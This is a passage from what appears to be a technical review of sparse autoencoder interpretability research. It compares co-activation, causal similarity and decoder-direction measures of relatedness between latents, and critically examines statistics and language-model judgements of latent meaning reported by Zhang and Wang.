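Low co-activation rules out high causal similarity, but partly because of how causal similarity is measured. The measure compares the effects of two latents on the same inputs, so two latents that never fire together score 0 even if they affect the output in the same way. Zhang and Wang's latents for articles and possessives come close to never firing together, with only 7 co-activations. If their activation strengths were constant, their activation similarity would be 0.05, and their causal similarity could be no higher.

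Yet adding either direction to the model had a similar effect. Over 18 prompts, the two directions raised the model's score for the next word "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. The two sets of changes had a cosine of 0.94, but this covers only one word, and any two lists of mostly positive numbers have a fairly high cosine. More convincingly, two other latents that fire equally often but have different directions had an average effect on the score that was 0.47 lower.

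The limit can also fail when the Jacobian varies between inputs, as it does in real language models. Suppose two latents each fire at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens and share 100 of them, so their activation similarity is 0.1. If the output is ten times as sensitive to both directions on the shared tokens as on the others, the shared tokens dominate the average and the causal similarity can reach 0.92. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a more general limit that weights each input by this sensitivity, but calculating it requires the Jacobian for every input.

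The linear approximation in step 1 also introduces error, and it is less reliable for strong activations because removing them is a larger change. Suvorikova and colleagues' main experiments compare activations and do not measure causal effects, so it is unclear how closely real SAEs follow the simple formula.

### Could sparsity alone make latents fire alike?

Zhang and Wang argue that latents may fire in similar patterns because they face the same sparsity constraints, even if they have no meaning in common. They therefore prefer to detect redundant latents by their decoder directions. They reason that because a language model's activation vectors all point in broadly similar directions, a latent whose encoder weights also pointed that way would fire on almost every input, which SAE training discourages.

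As this predicts, the encoder weights in their SAEs are nearly perpendicular to the average activation, typically at angles of 88 to 93 degrees. Zhang and Wang conclude that sparsity is the main influence on the direction of encoder weights. If so, similar encoder weights would be poor evidence of similar meaning.

The angles only weakly support this conclusion. In a model with 768 activation entries, such as GPT-2 small, a random direction is usually within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to the average activation. Encoder weights could therefore have these angles without any pressure from sparsity. Two latents that are both perpendicular to one direction can also still differ in the other 767 dimensions. Decoder directions, which Zhang and Wang consider meaningful, have similar angles, from 90 to 94 degrees.

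In their data, encoder weights also contain much of the same information as decoder directions. Across all pairs of latents, the average cosine between encoder weights was between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on how much the latents contribute to the SAE's total activation. For pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the average was between 0.43 and 0.66. This would be surprising if sparsity determined the encoder weights and meaning determined only the decoder directions.

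Two latents can fire equally often without firing on the same tokens. Requiring latents to fire rarely can give two of them similar firing rates, but any score that corrects for chance already accounts for those rates.

Zhang and Wang's reasoning suggests that sparsity should work against unrelated latents firing together. They point out that if two latents always fire together at the same strength, an SAE could replace them with a single latent that writes the sum of their directions, which would lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. The matched comparison fits this, as only 2.1% of pairs with dissimilar directions had nearly the same firing set.

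That percentage could still matter in a search of a whole dictionary. Pairs with dissimilar directions vastly outnumber aligned ones there, so they could make up many of the pairs with the highest co-activation scores. Some of these would be related in other ways, like the latents for the decade and last digit of a year, so dissimilar directions don't prove that a pair's co-activation is meaningless.

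Sparsity rules might also make latents fire together in a way that Zhang and Wang's argument doesn't cover. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, even if only a few latents describe that token well. Weakly active latents could fill the remaining places and fire together without having much in common. If so, their overlap should mostly disappear at a higher activation threshold.

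### Judgements of meaning

The most direct test would be to ask people or language models whether latents with high scores have related meanings. Some results already described suggest that they do. Bykov and colleagues' distances between image units agreed moderately with human word categories, and the labels of GPT-2 latents tended to be more alike when the latents' Pearson correlations were higher.

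Zhang and Wang used a language model to describe latents from 136 SAEs and compared the descriptions of about 95,000 pairs of latents. Pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

They treat this as evidence that decoder directions reflect meaning. But the language model wrote each description from the contexts that activate the latent most, so two latents with the same top contexts would get similar descriptions whatever their directions. The result therefore depends on those contexts being informative about meaning. Correlating description similarity with firing overlap for the same pairs would show whether direction or co-activation better predicts it.

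In another test, Zhang and Wang examined pairs of latents that have aligned directions but fire at largely separate positions. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, up to eight contexts for each latent and asked how the two were related. They asked about every pair twice, swapping the order of the latents, and did not tell the model which pairs had aligned directions. They counted a pair as siblings only if both answers described the latents as different kinds of the same broader thing.

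| Pairs | Siblings | Not enough evidence to judge |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned pairs in the test | 15.8% | 51.4% |
| Aligned pairs with a matched control | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Controls with dissimilar directions | 3.3% | 56.7% |

The matched groups were probably small. Their percentages fit groups of 30, which would mean four sibling pairs among the aligned latents and one among the controls. That difference could easily be due to chance. The test also included no pairs with high firing overlap, so it doesn't show whether high co-activation scores indicate related meanings.

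It does give examples of related latents that co-activation scores would miss. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.76, and they were identified in both judgements as plural and singular pronouns. In a fresh sample of text, the two latents never fired on the same token.
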